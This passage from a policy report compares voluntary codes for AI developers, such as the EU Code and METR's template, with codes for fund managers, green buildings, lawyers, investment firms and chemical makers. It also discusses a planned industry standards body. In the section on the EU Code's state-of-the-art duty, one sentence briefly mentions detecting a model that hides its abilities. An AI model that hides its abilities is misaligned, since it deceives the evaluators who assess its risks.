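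This template is stricter than METR's full one in one respect. It has an internal committee and an outside organisation jointly "make a final determination" about which dangerous capabilities the company can rule out, whereas in the August 2025 version of the full template, outside assessment "may inform decisions". But METR warns that the smaller template's Frontier Measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers, and suggests making them considerably more detailed.

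The template leaves the benchmark limits blank but, as a guide, gives scores for older models, such as 76.6% on a mathematics test for OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. A developer that set its limits below those scores would now reach the Frontier Measures with a model far behind the best, and would be tempted to raise the limits. The template allows this if a committee chosen by the developer approves the change two weeks ahead and the developer publishes it. The developer must consult an outside auditor every three to six months, but the auditor has no veto over new limits, so the automatic tier depends partly on the developer's restraint.

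### Optional and lighter duties in the EU Code

A company can sign a single chapter of the EU Code, as xAI did. A company with no systemic-risk models would sign the safety chapter mainly to show customers that it is careful. The European Commission says such a company should specify which of its models the chapter will cover. Customers would need to check that the model they are buying is one of them.

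Other reliefs depend on the size of the company. A small or medium-sized signatory can give less detail in its reports on models, to the extent that its size and capacity require. It can have one board member, rather than a committee, oversee risk, and it can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Size is a poor guide to danger, because a company with few employees can still release a very capable model. But paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's time, and these reliefs reduce it without removing the duty to assess risks.

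A model can also qualify for lighter duties if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. It can then release the model without outside testing or a public summary of its report.

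The reference model has normally been through the full assessment itself. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

### A duty to go beyond best practice

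The EU Code sets its floor above best practice, because Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

If the leading developers all copied an excellent template and accepted it as the best available, it would become best practice, and copying it would no longer be enough to meet the duty. METR also reads the duty as a requirement to "meet and exceed" best practices. A company can still copy the parts that don't need to be new, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, but it has to improve on the template somewhere.

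In principle, a duty to go beyond best practice should keep raising commitments. When one developer finds a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, and other developers accept the method, all of them have to look for a better one. But the duty doesn't specify how far beyond best practice a company must go, and a regulator can't sensibly expect every company to be ahead of every other.

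Other parts of the chapter are less strict. Companies can take "appropriate" measures based on best practice, though according to a recital they will "often" need the state of the art, except where a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. A company must also be able to justify to the AI Office its choice of a particular best practice or a more advanced method. One workable reading is that a framework must be at the forefront as a whole, but many of its clauses can be standard.

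### When a regulator graded fund managers

The UK Stewardship Code sets out how fund managers and other investors should look after their clients' interests in the companies they invest in. When the FRC graded the code's signatories, the code worked by comply or explain, like the UK's code for company boards. The FRC (2015) announced in December 2015 that it would publicly sort the signatories into tiers, to help clients choose fund managers and to give managers a commercial reason to improve.

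The FRC assigned the tiers itself, based on the quality of each signatory's public statement. According to the governance firm Manifest, it had planned two tiers but added a third to separate signatories that had tried to improve from those that had not. The FRC's *Tiering of signatories to the Stewardship Code* (2016) reports that more than 120 of the nearly 300 signatories were in Tier 1 by November 2016, up from about 40 at the start of the exercise. More than 200 had contacted the FRC to discuss their statements.

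The 40 asset managers in Tier 3, the lowest tier, had six months to improve or leave the list. When the FRC abolished the tier in August 2017, it reported that about 20 had improved and the rest had left (FRC, 2017).

Most of the improvement came before the FRC published the grades, so clients could not yet have acted on them. Signatories may have expected clients to react, or may have wanted to avoid a low grade from their regulator. There was no comparison group, but the number in Tier 1 tripled during the exercise, and the grading and the advice that came with it seem the most likely cause.

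However, the FRC graded what signatories wrote, not how they invested. Many admitted to the FRC that they did far more stewardship than they reported, so they could earn a better grade by describing their existing work more fully. Grading AI safety frameworks might similarly make them clearer and save readers time without leading to more testing. Some of the weakest signatories also left the list without improving, which raised its average quality.

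Tier 1 status did little to help clients choose between large managers, because Tier 1 signatories managed nearly 90% of the assets held by members of the Investment Association, the industry's trade body. In March 2021 the FRC said it might grade signatories again, but a year later it had dropped the idea, according to the blog post *UK: FRC announces new Stewardship Code signatories* (2022).

### Buildings that just pass

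LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, records a building's exact score as well as its level. Builders earn points for measures ranging from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land. The total determines whether the building is rated Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum.

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, studied 5,238 construction projects under versions of LEED that offered up to 69 points. The Certified level began at 26 points, Silver at 33, Gold at 39 and Platinum at 52. If the levels didn't affect builders' decisions, the number of buildings should change smoothly from one score to the next. Matisoff and colleagues estimated that smooth pattern by fitting a curve that left out the buildings closest to the cut-offs, then compared it with the actual numbers.

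Matisoff and colleagues found fewer buildings than expected just below the cut-offs for LEED levels and clusters just above them. A building with 39 points should perform about as well as one with 38, so they attributed the clustering to the marketing value of a higher level. Many builders did the minimum for their level, as critics of labels would expect. But some had evidently added points to reach a cut-off they would otherwise have missed, and the researchers conclude that the levels led to greener buildings. Every project in the data had sought certification, so the study can't show how green the buildings would have been without LEED.

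An article in the trade publication Building Enclosure describes a similar pattern in 30,000 later projects. The most common score was exactly the minimum among Gold buildings and one point above the minimum among Silver buildings. But the most common score at the basic level was 48, two points short of Silver. Some of these builders may have aimed for Silver and failed, or decided that the last two points cost too much.

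A builder's choice of certification level also depends on the ratings of nearby buildings. Rysman and colleagues studied this using the order in which buildings in the same local market were certified between 2000 and 2014. New buildings tended to choose a higher level where earlier ones had low ratings, and a lower level where earlier ones had high ratings. This effect accounted for 16.5% of the variation in choices that observed factors explained. In the unravelling account, each developer that reveals its rating pressures the next to do the same, but some builders evidently responded to highly rated rivals by choosing a lower level. An AI developer might likewise sell a cheaper product that only meets the floor.

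Rysman and colleagues then simulated a version of LEED with two levels instead of four. Some of the weaker buildings improved to reach the upper level, but total investment in earning points fell. With two levels, investment was highest when the cut-off was between Silver and Gold. A cut-off at Platinum affected very few buildings, while one at Silver let many builders who would have reached Gold stop earlier. An above-floor safety code might likewise do the most good if it were set above what most developers do now but still within reach of many. This is tentative, because the simulation was about buildings and assumed that builders don't anticipate what later rivals will do.

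LEED also shows how small administrative costs can be compared with the cost of meeting a higher standard. Registration cost roughly $450 to $600 and certification $2,500. An estimate cited by Rysman and colleagues puts the extra cost of a building at 0.66% for Certified and 6.5% for Platinum. For a building that would otherwise cost $10 million, that is $66,000 for Certified and $650,000 for Platinum. If stricter safety testing is similarly expensive, a ready-made text will save a developer only a small part of the cost of the higher level.

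### Who chooses Cyber Essentials Plus?

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers two certificates. Both require the same five basic protections, including firewalls and regular software updates, but the higher one requires stronger proof. For the standard certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the certification body also carries out a technical audit.

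In the year to June 2026, organisations earned 46,245 standard certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The newsletter's combined total of 61,430 counts many organisations twice, because every Plus holder also needs a standard certificate (CyberSmart, *Cyber Essentials Statistics*, 2026). The table therefore uses the standard certificates as the base.

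| Size of organisation | Standard certificates | Of which also Plus | Share with Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 employees | 16,555 | 4,555 | 28% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 4,801 | 30% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 3,679 | 40% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 2,150 | 50% |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 33% |

The scheme began in June 2014, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, and two-thirds of certificates are still at the standard level rather than Plus. If customers had seen the lack of Plus as a sign of weakness, many more organisations would probably have it by now. Developers who used the RAIL generator for AI licences also added few optional clauses.

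But the floor doesn't seem to be drawing organisations away from Plus either. The number of standard certificates rose by about 40% in the two years to June 2026, while the share with Plus rose from 32% to 33%. These figures don't show what the organisations would have done if there had been only one level.

It is also unclear why organisations choose Plus. Large ones may find the audit easier to afford, or their customers may demand it. The scheme collects reasons only for the standard certificate, which about 29% of applicants say a customer, regulator, insurer or other outsider required. CyberSmart warns that some companies counted as voluntary may have felt pressure from customers without a formal requirement.

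### One promise at two levels

A code could offer a promise of outside testing at both levels, with shared definitions.

*Definitions.* "A covered model is one we trained using more than 10^25 operations. We release a model when we give anyone outside the company, other than an evaluator, access to it. An independent evaluator shares no owners or managers with us and receives less than 10% of its income from us."

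*Floor.* "Before we release a covered model, at least one independent evaluator will test whether it can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons. On the day of release, we will publish the evaluator's name and the dates of the tests."

*Above-floor version.* "We make the floor promise and add the following. At least two independent evaluators will each have 20 business days to test the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. We will not release the model until our board has replied in writing to both evaluators' reports. Each evaluator may publish its findings without our approval 30 business days after sending them to us."

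The two time limits and the access to a version with few safeguards are adapted from the EU Code. The 10% limit and the second evaluator are invented, and a real code would need evidence for them. The words "and add the following" prevent the dispute Goetz and Scott describe over whether a company's own terms add to or replace the standard ones.

| What an auditor could check | Floor | Above-floor version |
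|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computing records for each released model | The same |
| Independence | One evaluator's owners, managers and income | The same for two evaluators |
| Testing | A record of tests on each named risk | Logs showing 20 business days of access each, including to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Timing | Test dates against the first outside access | Dates of both reports and the board's replies against the release date |
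| Publication | The notice on the day of release | Evaluators' contracts, for terms that restrict publication |

An auditor could check almost all of this from dated records, without deciding what "appropriate" means. An expert would still have to judge whether the tests were any good. Even under the above-floor version, the board could reject both reports and release the model anyway. METR's pre-frontier template is stronger on this point because it requires outside approval before further training, but fewer developers would probably make that commitment.

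For a signatory of the EU Code's safety chapter, the floor adds little, because the Code already requires outside evaluators in most cases. The above-floor version removes the Code's exceptions and requires a second evaluator, so customers would learn something new if a signatory adopted it.

If AI developers behave like builders seeking LEED certification, many that adopt the above-floor version will give each evaluator exactly 20 days. The code could require them to publish the actual number of days alongside the level. Customers could then tell a developer that allowed 20 days from one that allowed 60.

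## What do professional conduct codes show?

In 1969, the American Bar Association (ABA), the national professional association for lawyers, adopted a model code that combined minimum standards with higher aims. It replaced the code in 1983, after some courts had started treating the aims as binding rules.

Some professions have used model codes long enough for us to see who adopts them and, in a few cases, whether they change conduct. Lawyers' codes bind individuals, who need a licence to work. The codes that investment firms claim to follow are closer to an AI developer's commitments, because each firm decides whether to make the claim and its clients can ask about it. The most useful studies of conduct come from software development and the chemical industry.

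### From canons to rules

According to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*, the association based its first code, the 1908 Canons of Professional Ethics, mainly on an Alabama code of 1887. That code drew on a judge's lectures and a law professor's fifty resolutions.

Many of the 32 canons were vague, such as the one calling for lawyers to show "candor and fairness" to the court and to each other. *In the Shadow of the Shrine* (Niehoff, 2008) explains that the ABA was then a small voluntary organisation that wanted to set its members apart from other lawyers. The wording became a problem when most states adopted the Canons and began to punish lawyers under them. A lawyer accused of unfairness could object that the text did not explain what fairness required.

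The 1969 Model Code was supposed to separate minimum duties from ideals. Its nine canons served mostly as headings. Its 129 "ethical considerations" described what lawyers should strive for, and its 43 "disciplinary rules" stated what they had to do to avoid punishment. For example, one ethical consideration made every lawyer responsible for improving the competence of the profession, while a disciplinary rule only forbade neglecting a client's case.

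In practice, the considerations and the rules were hard to keep separate. The Code let disciplinary bodies use the considerations to interpret the rules, and many considerations read like duties. Some courts decided they could discipline a lawyer for violating a consideration alone. Texas and Virginia adopted the Code without the statement that distinguished the considerations from the rules, which probably made the considerations compulsory there.

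Robert Kutak, who chaired the commission that wrote the next code, warned that aspirational standards tend "to become enforceable rules". In 1981 his commission offered its draft in two formats, one that kept the old code's layers and one with numbered rules followed by explanatory comments. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* records that the House of Delegates chose the second, simpler format by a large majority. The House adopted the Model Rules in August 1983, with almost all the openly aspirational language removed.

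Some ideals came back anyway. Rule 1.3 requires "reasonable diligence", and in 1983 the official comment added that a lawyer should also act with dedication and zeal. Nearly twenty years later, the ABA changed "should" to "must". As Niehoff points out, the rule now sets a modest standard for how hard a lawyer must work for a client and the comment sets a much higher one, although comments are only meant to explain the rules. Lawyers' groups also wrote separate creeds of professionalism, which are not binding.

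Large AI developers run a similar risk under SB 53 if they publish their hopes in their frameworks. They can put those hopes in a separate document instead, as Anthropic reportedly did with its older policy.

Texas and Virginia blurred the difference between rules and ideals by leaving out one introductory statement. A version stricter than the minimum avoids this confusion only if each adopter clearly records that it has chosen the stricter text.

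### Why did state courts adopt the Model Rules?

The Model Rules have no legal force until a state adopts them. The state's highest court usually does this, as Moliterno explains in *Place-Based Versus Practice-Based Norms for American Lawyers*, and the rules then apply to everyone licensed to practise in that state.

The ABA's text is a default that courts can change when drafting their rules, but lawyers can't opt out of the rules a court adopts. The state can suspend lawyers who break them or take away their licences.

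States adopted the rules quickly at first and then more slowly. The dates in the American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) show 30 states adopting them by the end of 1988 and 38 by the end of 1993. The other 12 followed over the next 25 years, including New York in December 2008, Maine in 2009, and California, whose version took effect in November 2018. Many of the states that adopted late already had rules based on the 1969 Code, which their lawyers knew and their courts had interpreted.

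Nebraska had a practical reason to switch to the Model Rules, which it did in 2005. New lawyers there had to pass a national ethics exam based on those rules. *Symposium*, a collection of articles from when Nebraska was considering the change, notes that the state's lawyers therefore had to learn one set of rules for the exam and another for their work. An AI safety code could gain users in the same way if auditors trained on it or regulators designed their reporting forms around it.

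Adopting the common text also lets a state use other states' decisions. If an Ohio court rules on what a phrase means, a Nebraska court interpreting the same phrase can borrow that reasoning. An ABA committee has issued opinions on legal ethics since the 1920s, and these also help settle what the wording means. Critics objected that many states had amended important rules, so decisions from elsewhere might not help much.

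States change some of the model rules much more than others. Most made no changes to Rule 2.1, which requires a lawyer to give independent and candid advice, but nearly all made extensive changes to the more detailed Rule 1.15, on how lawyers look after their clients' property.

States also disagree about confidentiality, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part I* finds that no other part of their rules varies more. The ABA's version covers all "information relating to the representation of a client". Niehoff notes that a literal reading would include something the lawyer learned from a popular website. Michigan kept a version closer to the 1969 text, which protected legally privileged information, anything that would embarrass or injure the client, and whatever the client had asked the lawyer to keep secret.

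States can also refuse a rule altogether. By September 2018, nine had rejected the ABA's rule against harassment and discrimination by lawyers, according to the Daily Journal's *California is one of few states implementing new anti-harassment rule* (2018). California adopted a narrower version.

When California overhauled its rules, its Supreme Court approved 27 of 70 proposals as written, approved 42 with changes, and rejected one. According to Hinshaw's *California Adopts New Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), California adopted the ABA's numbering but kept many rules that differ from the ABA's. The shared numbering lets a lawyer from another state quickly find California's rule on a subject and see how it differs. The ABA also publishes tables that compare each state's version of each rule.

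AI developers could make their frameworks easier to compare by using the same section numbers, without agreeing on thresholds. If every framework covered cyberattacks in section 3.2, a reader could put twelve versions of that section side by side. METR's template offers a common structure, but companies have no particular reason to keep its section numbers.

The lawyers' experience also suggests writing a model code for governments to adopt, in addition to the ones for companies. If California, New York and Illinois had started from one text, their frontier-AI laws would differ less. A code enacted as law would also bind developers whether or not they liked it. A state could still change the parts it disagreed with, perhaps the thresholds.

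### Codes that firms claim to follow

CFA Institute, an association for investment professionals, maintains two codes for investment firms. The *Asset Manager Code* covers general conduct. For example, it requires firms to act for their clients' benefit and to give them accurate and timely information. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are more technical and govern how a firm calculates and presents its investment returns.

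Suppose a firm manages three equally large portfolios using the same strategy, and they return 12%, 6% and 0%. The firm could truthfully advertise the 12%, but this would mislead an investor who relied on it. Under GIPS, the firm has to group comparable portfolios into a "composite" and report the combined result, which here is 6%. AI developers could similarly publish only their most flattering safety tests. The EU Code addresses this by requiring random samples from every relevant evaluation, though the samples go to the AI Office.

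To claim compliance with the Asset Manager Code, a firm compares its practices with the code, changes those that fall short and notifies CFA Institute, but nobody has to check that it has done so correctly. CFA Institute's *Organizations Claiming Compliance with the Asset Manager Code* warns that the listed firms have identified themselves as compliant, and that the institute neither verifies their claims nor enforces the code.

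The procedure for GIPS starts in a similar way. According to CFA Institute (2025), a firm must submit a notification form before it publicly claims compliance, and must update it every year. But the firm also reports on the form whether it has been "verified" in the past 24 months, meaning that an independent verifier has tested its policies and procedures for complying with the standards.

Verification is voluntary, but most firms that claim compliance pay for it. CFA Institute's *GIPS Compliance by the Numbers* (2024) reports that 1,778 organisations claimed compliance at the end of 2023, and that 1,468 of them (83%) said they had been verified. These figures include 21 asset owners, such as pension funds, which manage their own money and don't compete for clients.

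GIPS is especially common among the largest firms. CFA Institute (2016) found that 74 of the world's top 100 asset managers claimed compliance at the end of 2014. CFA Institute's *Out of Top 100 Asset Management Firms Globally, 85 Claim GIPS Compliance* (2017) reported 85, and the count published in January 2024 was also 85, including all of the top 25. However, a firm can claim compliance for only some of its assets, much as xAI signed only one chapter of the EU Code.

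Confluence's *Beyond Compliance* (2025) puts the total at 1,668 organisations in December 2025, about 6% fewer than two years earlier. CFA Institute had already noted rapid consolidation in the industry, so mergers may explain some of the fall.

A firm that doesn't claim GIPS compliance doesn't have to explain why, whereas a British company that departs from the corporate governance code does. But a firm that falsely claims compliance can face legal action. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged ZPR Investment Management, a small Florida firm, with falsely claiming GIPS compliance in its advertisements. The standards were voluntary, but the firm had used its claim to attract investors. The Federal Trade Commission could treat an AI developer's false claim to follow a safety code similarly.

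### One question from a client

CFA Institute first promoted the Asset Manager Code to the firms that would have to follow it, then to their clients. CFA Institute's *1,200 Firms and Counting* (2015) says the code ultimately caught investment managers' attention because pension funds and other asset owners had noticed it.

These clients typically choose a manager by sending out a request for proposals with a long list of questions. The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund and the Washington State Investment Board added questions about the Asset Manager Code to theirs. The New York State Teachers' Retirement System agreed to ask too, and because it manages some of its own money, it also claimed compliance. By October 2015, more than 1,200 firms in 38 countries had registered. CFA Institute said several prominent firms had registered the year before because of this interest from clients, though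 it gave no evidence beyond the timing.

A client such as a pension fund can easily ask every candidate manager whether it complies with a code of conduct. The fund doesn't have to draft a clause on fair dealing, negotiate it with each manager or even read the whole code. A manager that answers "no" may have to explain itself. A standard code makes this possible because the question means roughly the same thing to everyone.

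Clients' indifference may also explain why GIPS has spread least among managers of "alternative" investments such as private equity. Sean Gilligan, a consultant who serves on the GIPS technical committee, told Shashoua (2026), in *Global Investment Performance Standards*, that these managers don't want to comply unless they have to, and that their clients don't want to limit whom they can hire. He added that it was hard to persuade firms to spend time and money on compliance that didn't bring in more investors.

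CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Asset Owner Performance Survey Report* (2025) found that only 8% of asset owners surveyed in 2024 required managers of illiquid assets, which are hard to sell quickly, to claim compliance with GIPS. But 41% either required it or asked about it.

It is hard to tell whether clients' questions cause firms to comply. Clients may ask managers of ordinary shares for GIPS compliance because most of them already comply, so asking rules out few candidates. If that is the main reason, questionnaires would help an already popular code more than a new one, and the sponsors of a new code would first have to win over some leading firms.

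A bank buying an AI system could ask a similar question, such as "Do you follow the EU Code's safety chapter, and has an outside auditor confirmed this in the past 24 months?" Developers' answers would be easy to compare. But a bank that insisted on "yes" might have to give up the model it liked best, since only a few companies make the most capable ones. The bank would also have less reason to insist than a pension fund does, because GIPS protects the fund itself, while much of the safety chapter protects other people.

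### Does reading a code change decisions?

High adoption figures don't show that a code improves behavior. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics for decades. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the ACM code of ethics and compared their decisions with those of a control group. They found that this instruction had no effect on the decisions of either the students or the professionals.

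The experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may answer differently on paper than they act at work. Participants considered the code only briefly and faced no consequences for ignoring it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) cites the study for the claim that the code had no impact on practitioners' work practices. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the participants were answering questions, not doing their jobs.

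Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies developing AI systems. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful, but all answered "no" when asked whether their AI development practices did so. One, who worked on a medical system, explained that strict regulations already determined much of what the company did, so its staff thought about ethics even less. But the company had procedures that staff had to follow even when they weren't thinking about ethics. Five companies are too few to represent the industry, and the interviews took place before any developer had published a frontier safety framework.

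CFA Institute warns in its Asset Manager Code that adopting a code "by itself is not sufficient to ensure ethical conduct" and that firms also need procedures to put it into practice.

The ACM result is therefore a stronger warning about vague AI commitments than about specific ones. If a company promises to "prioritise safety", an employee has to remember the promise and work out what it means during a busy week. But a company that promises to give two outside evaluators 20 business days with each model can put the tests in its release schedule and refuse to set a launch date until they are finished, so compliance depends less on any one person's memory.

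### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical manufacturers' association launched a code called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The code set out management practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with the public. At first, members didn't need outside certification and faced no explicit penalties for falling short.

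Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared companies in the programme with others in the same industry, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions. A company could join Responsible Care, benefit from the better reputation it gave the industry, and leave the expensive improvements to its competitors. A safety label has the same problem if a careless AI developer can claim it without doing the tests.

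Members may have differed from non-members in ways unrelated to the code. For example, a company that expected its pollution to attract criticism had more reason to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They still estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

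The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

If that explanation is right, AI developers might follow a voluntary code more closely where they would bear the damage themselves. They have commercial reasons to stop a competitor from stealing a model's weights, but less to lose if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. The scores for the White House commitments don't show whether this is true, because they measure only what companies disclosed.

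In 2005 the chemical association began requiring members to get outside certification. Both pollution studies use earlier data, so they can't show whether the audits reduced emissions. The auditors certified management systems rather than emissions, so their certificates had the same weakness as the ISO certificates that AI vendors can show to customers.

The chemical studies were possible because the law made plants report their emissions, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, and the government published the figures. Researchers have nothing similar for AI. Signatories of the EU Code report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to the public. If the AI Office published even anonymous totals for signatories and non-signatories, researchers could make a rough comparison, though a company with better monitoring might report more incidents because it noticed more.

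### How AI codes compare

The codes differ most in how easily someone can leave and what happens to those who break them.

| Code | Who writes it | Who is bound | Can they leave? | Who can punish a breach | What clients can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Model Rules | The ABA, then each state's court | Every lawyer licensed in the state | Only by giving up the licence | Courts and disciplinary bodies | The lawyer's licence and any public discipline |
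| Asset Manager Code | CFA Institute | Firms that claim compliance | Yes | Nobody under the code itself | Whether the firm is on the list |
| GIPS | CFA Institute | Firms that claim compliance | Yes | A regulator, if the claim misleads investors | The claim, verification and standardised returns |
| ACM code | The ACM | Its members | Yes, by leaving the ACM | The ACM, by ending membership | Very little |
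| Responsible Care | The chemical manufacturers' association | Member companies | Yes, by leaving the association | The association | Outside certification, since 2005 |
| EU Code | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | Signatories | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | The Commission, under the AI Act | The list of signatories and some summaries |
| A developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | Yes, by rewriting it | California, for large developers | The published text |

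The EU Code falls between GIPS and the lawyers' rules, because a company can leave the Code but is still bound by the law behind it. GIPS is better for clients than any of the AI codes, because clients can see whether a firm has paid for verification. A bank can look up whether a developer is on the list of EU Code signatories, but the list doesn't show whether anyone has checked the developer's compliance.

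### Where the comparison breaks down

A state court can stop a lawyer from practising, but AI developers have no professional licence to lose. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The Commission has this power whether or not the company signed the Code. Under SB 53, California can seek only fines, which the companies covered by the law could afford to pay.

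There are also far more lawyers than AI developers. The United States has more than a million, while the EU safety chapter was drafted with only a few companies in mind. Complaints against lawyers constantly test the wording of their rules and produce decisions that other lawyers can read. A dozen AI developers might produce one such decision every few years, so a vague phrase in a safety code could stay vague for a long time.

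Losing one company also matters more when there are so few. A state can disbar a lawyer without weakening its rules, but if the sponsor of an AI code expelled Google, the code would no longer cover a leading developer. The sponsor might therefore overlook a breach instead. Competitors that agree on common terms must also comply with antitrust law. An American engineers' society broke that law by banning competitive bidding in its code.

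A small group of signatories is easier for a regulator to watch closely. The AI Office can read every signatory's framework and every report on a new model. A state bar could not read all its lawyers' files, so it enforces its rules mainly when somebody complains.

The lawyers' rules also bind individuals, whereas AI codes bind companies. Suppose an executive tells a company's lawyer to hide a document from a court. The lawyer has a personal reason to refuse, because the punishment could end their career and would still affect them if they moved to another firm. An AI engineer told to skip a safety test has no licence at risk. The engineer can point to the company's framework, but the executive who gave the order may be able to have it changed.

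A licence for AI engineers would give them a similar reason to refuse. But engineers rarely decide by themselves whether to release a model, and the executives who do might not need a licence. A company could also move the work to a country that doesn't require licences. And a professional body would need an agreed standard of careful testing before it could discipline anyone for careless testing, which the frontier safety frameworks don't yet provide.

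Another part of the lawyers' rules might be easier to borrow. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer who works for an organisation may have to report a problem to someone more senior if someone there is acting against the organisation's interests. A safety code could require engineers to tell a board committee when the company is about to release a model without the tests it promised. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require them to report. A duty to report would make speaking up easier for a junior engineer, who could say that the code required it.

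## Who writes a standard code, and how is it kept up to date?

The American Bar Association has replaced its model code for lawyers twice since 1908, and one of its committees still issues opinions on what the rules mean. AI safety codes have no established author like this. METR, a non-profit, wrote a template and gave it away, while experts chosen by the European Commission led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. In September 2026 three of the largest American developers said they wanted to set standards themselves. These groups have different reasons for writing a code, which affect what it requires and whether anyone will revise it.

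### What the authors gain

The free-rider problem that discourages businesses from writing a standard text matters less to a non-profit, which has no owners to earn a profit for. *The Role of Nonprofits in the Production of Boilerplate* (2006), by the law professor Kevin Davis, discusses non-profits that write contract terms.

METR charges nothing for its template but gains influence over what developers promise. It may also gain work, since it evaluates AI models and the template has developers open their most capable models to independent evaluators. Readers should know about this interest, but it is no reason to distrust the template, because outside testing is sensible to ask for. METR also has no official authority, and nobody has a duty to maintain the text if METR moves on to other work.

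The EU Code's drafters had official backing, and their reward was presumably influence and reputation. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe several rounds of drafting, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. They call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and hope it can be a starting point for global standards.

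But the chairs could only advise on what happened next. They urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to set up a team to follow the latest AI research. They wrote that the Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that following the research was "nobody's job". An office in that position will struggle to notice when a clause has gone out of date.

Developers have the most to gain from writing the code, because they will have to follow it. They can leave out duties they dislike and describe the rest in terms that match their existing procedures. They also have the money and staff to keep the code up to date. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, whose planned work included a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards.

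### A standards body for the largest developers

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more ambitious standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted federal oversight, as well as reviews of new models that would be voluntary at first and might later be required before the models could be sold.

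The plan soon lost its federal part. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and explains that the earlier plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies do not appear to have launched the body since, so it is best treated as a plan.

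If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI launches, it could take on much of the work this report calls specification. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. According to Li's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, it would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made. A shared interpretation of "appropriate safeguards" would save auditors and customers a lot of time. But Stan notes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers, and a developer could ignore an interpretation it didn't like.

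The organisers must also decide whose models the standards cover. Li reports that the organisers don't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations, although the body would write the benchmarks used to decide who joins later. Its possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, a body funded by developers would also draw on METR's expertise.

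Two rival groups of developers, the signatories of the White House Accord and those of the Paris call, have also promised to write standards. On 3 December the Accord's signatories committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to all three groups. Three standards would be better than a separate one for each company, but readers would still have to work out how the three differ.

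### Would they write terms they already meet?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes a similar charge against the Accord. The newsletter argues that the Accord's signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a law based on it would mainly burden competitors that don't.

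Fixed costs make this worry reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code requires an outside audit costing $2 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.01% of it on the audit, but one with revenue of $20 million spends 10%. The large developer might support the audit purely because it hurts the small one.

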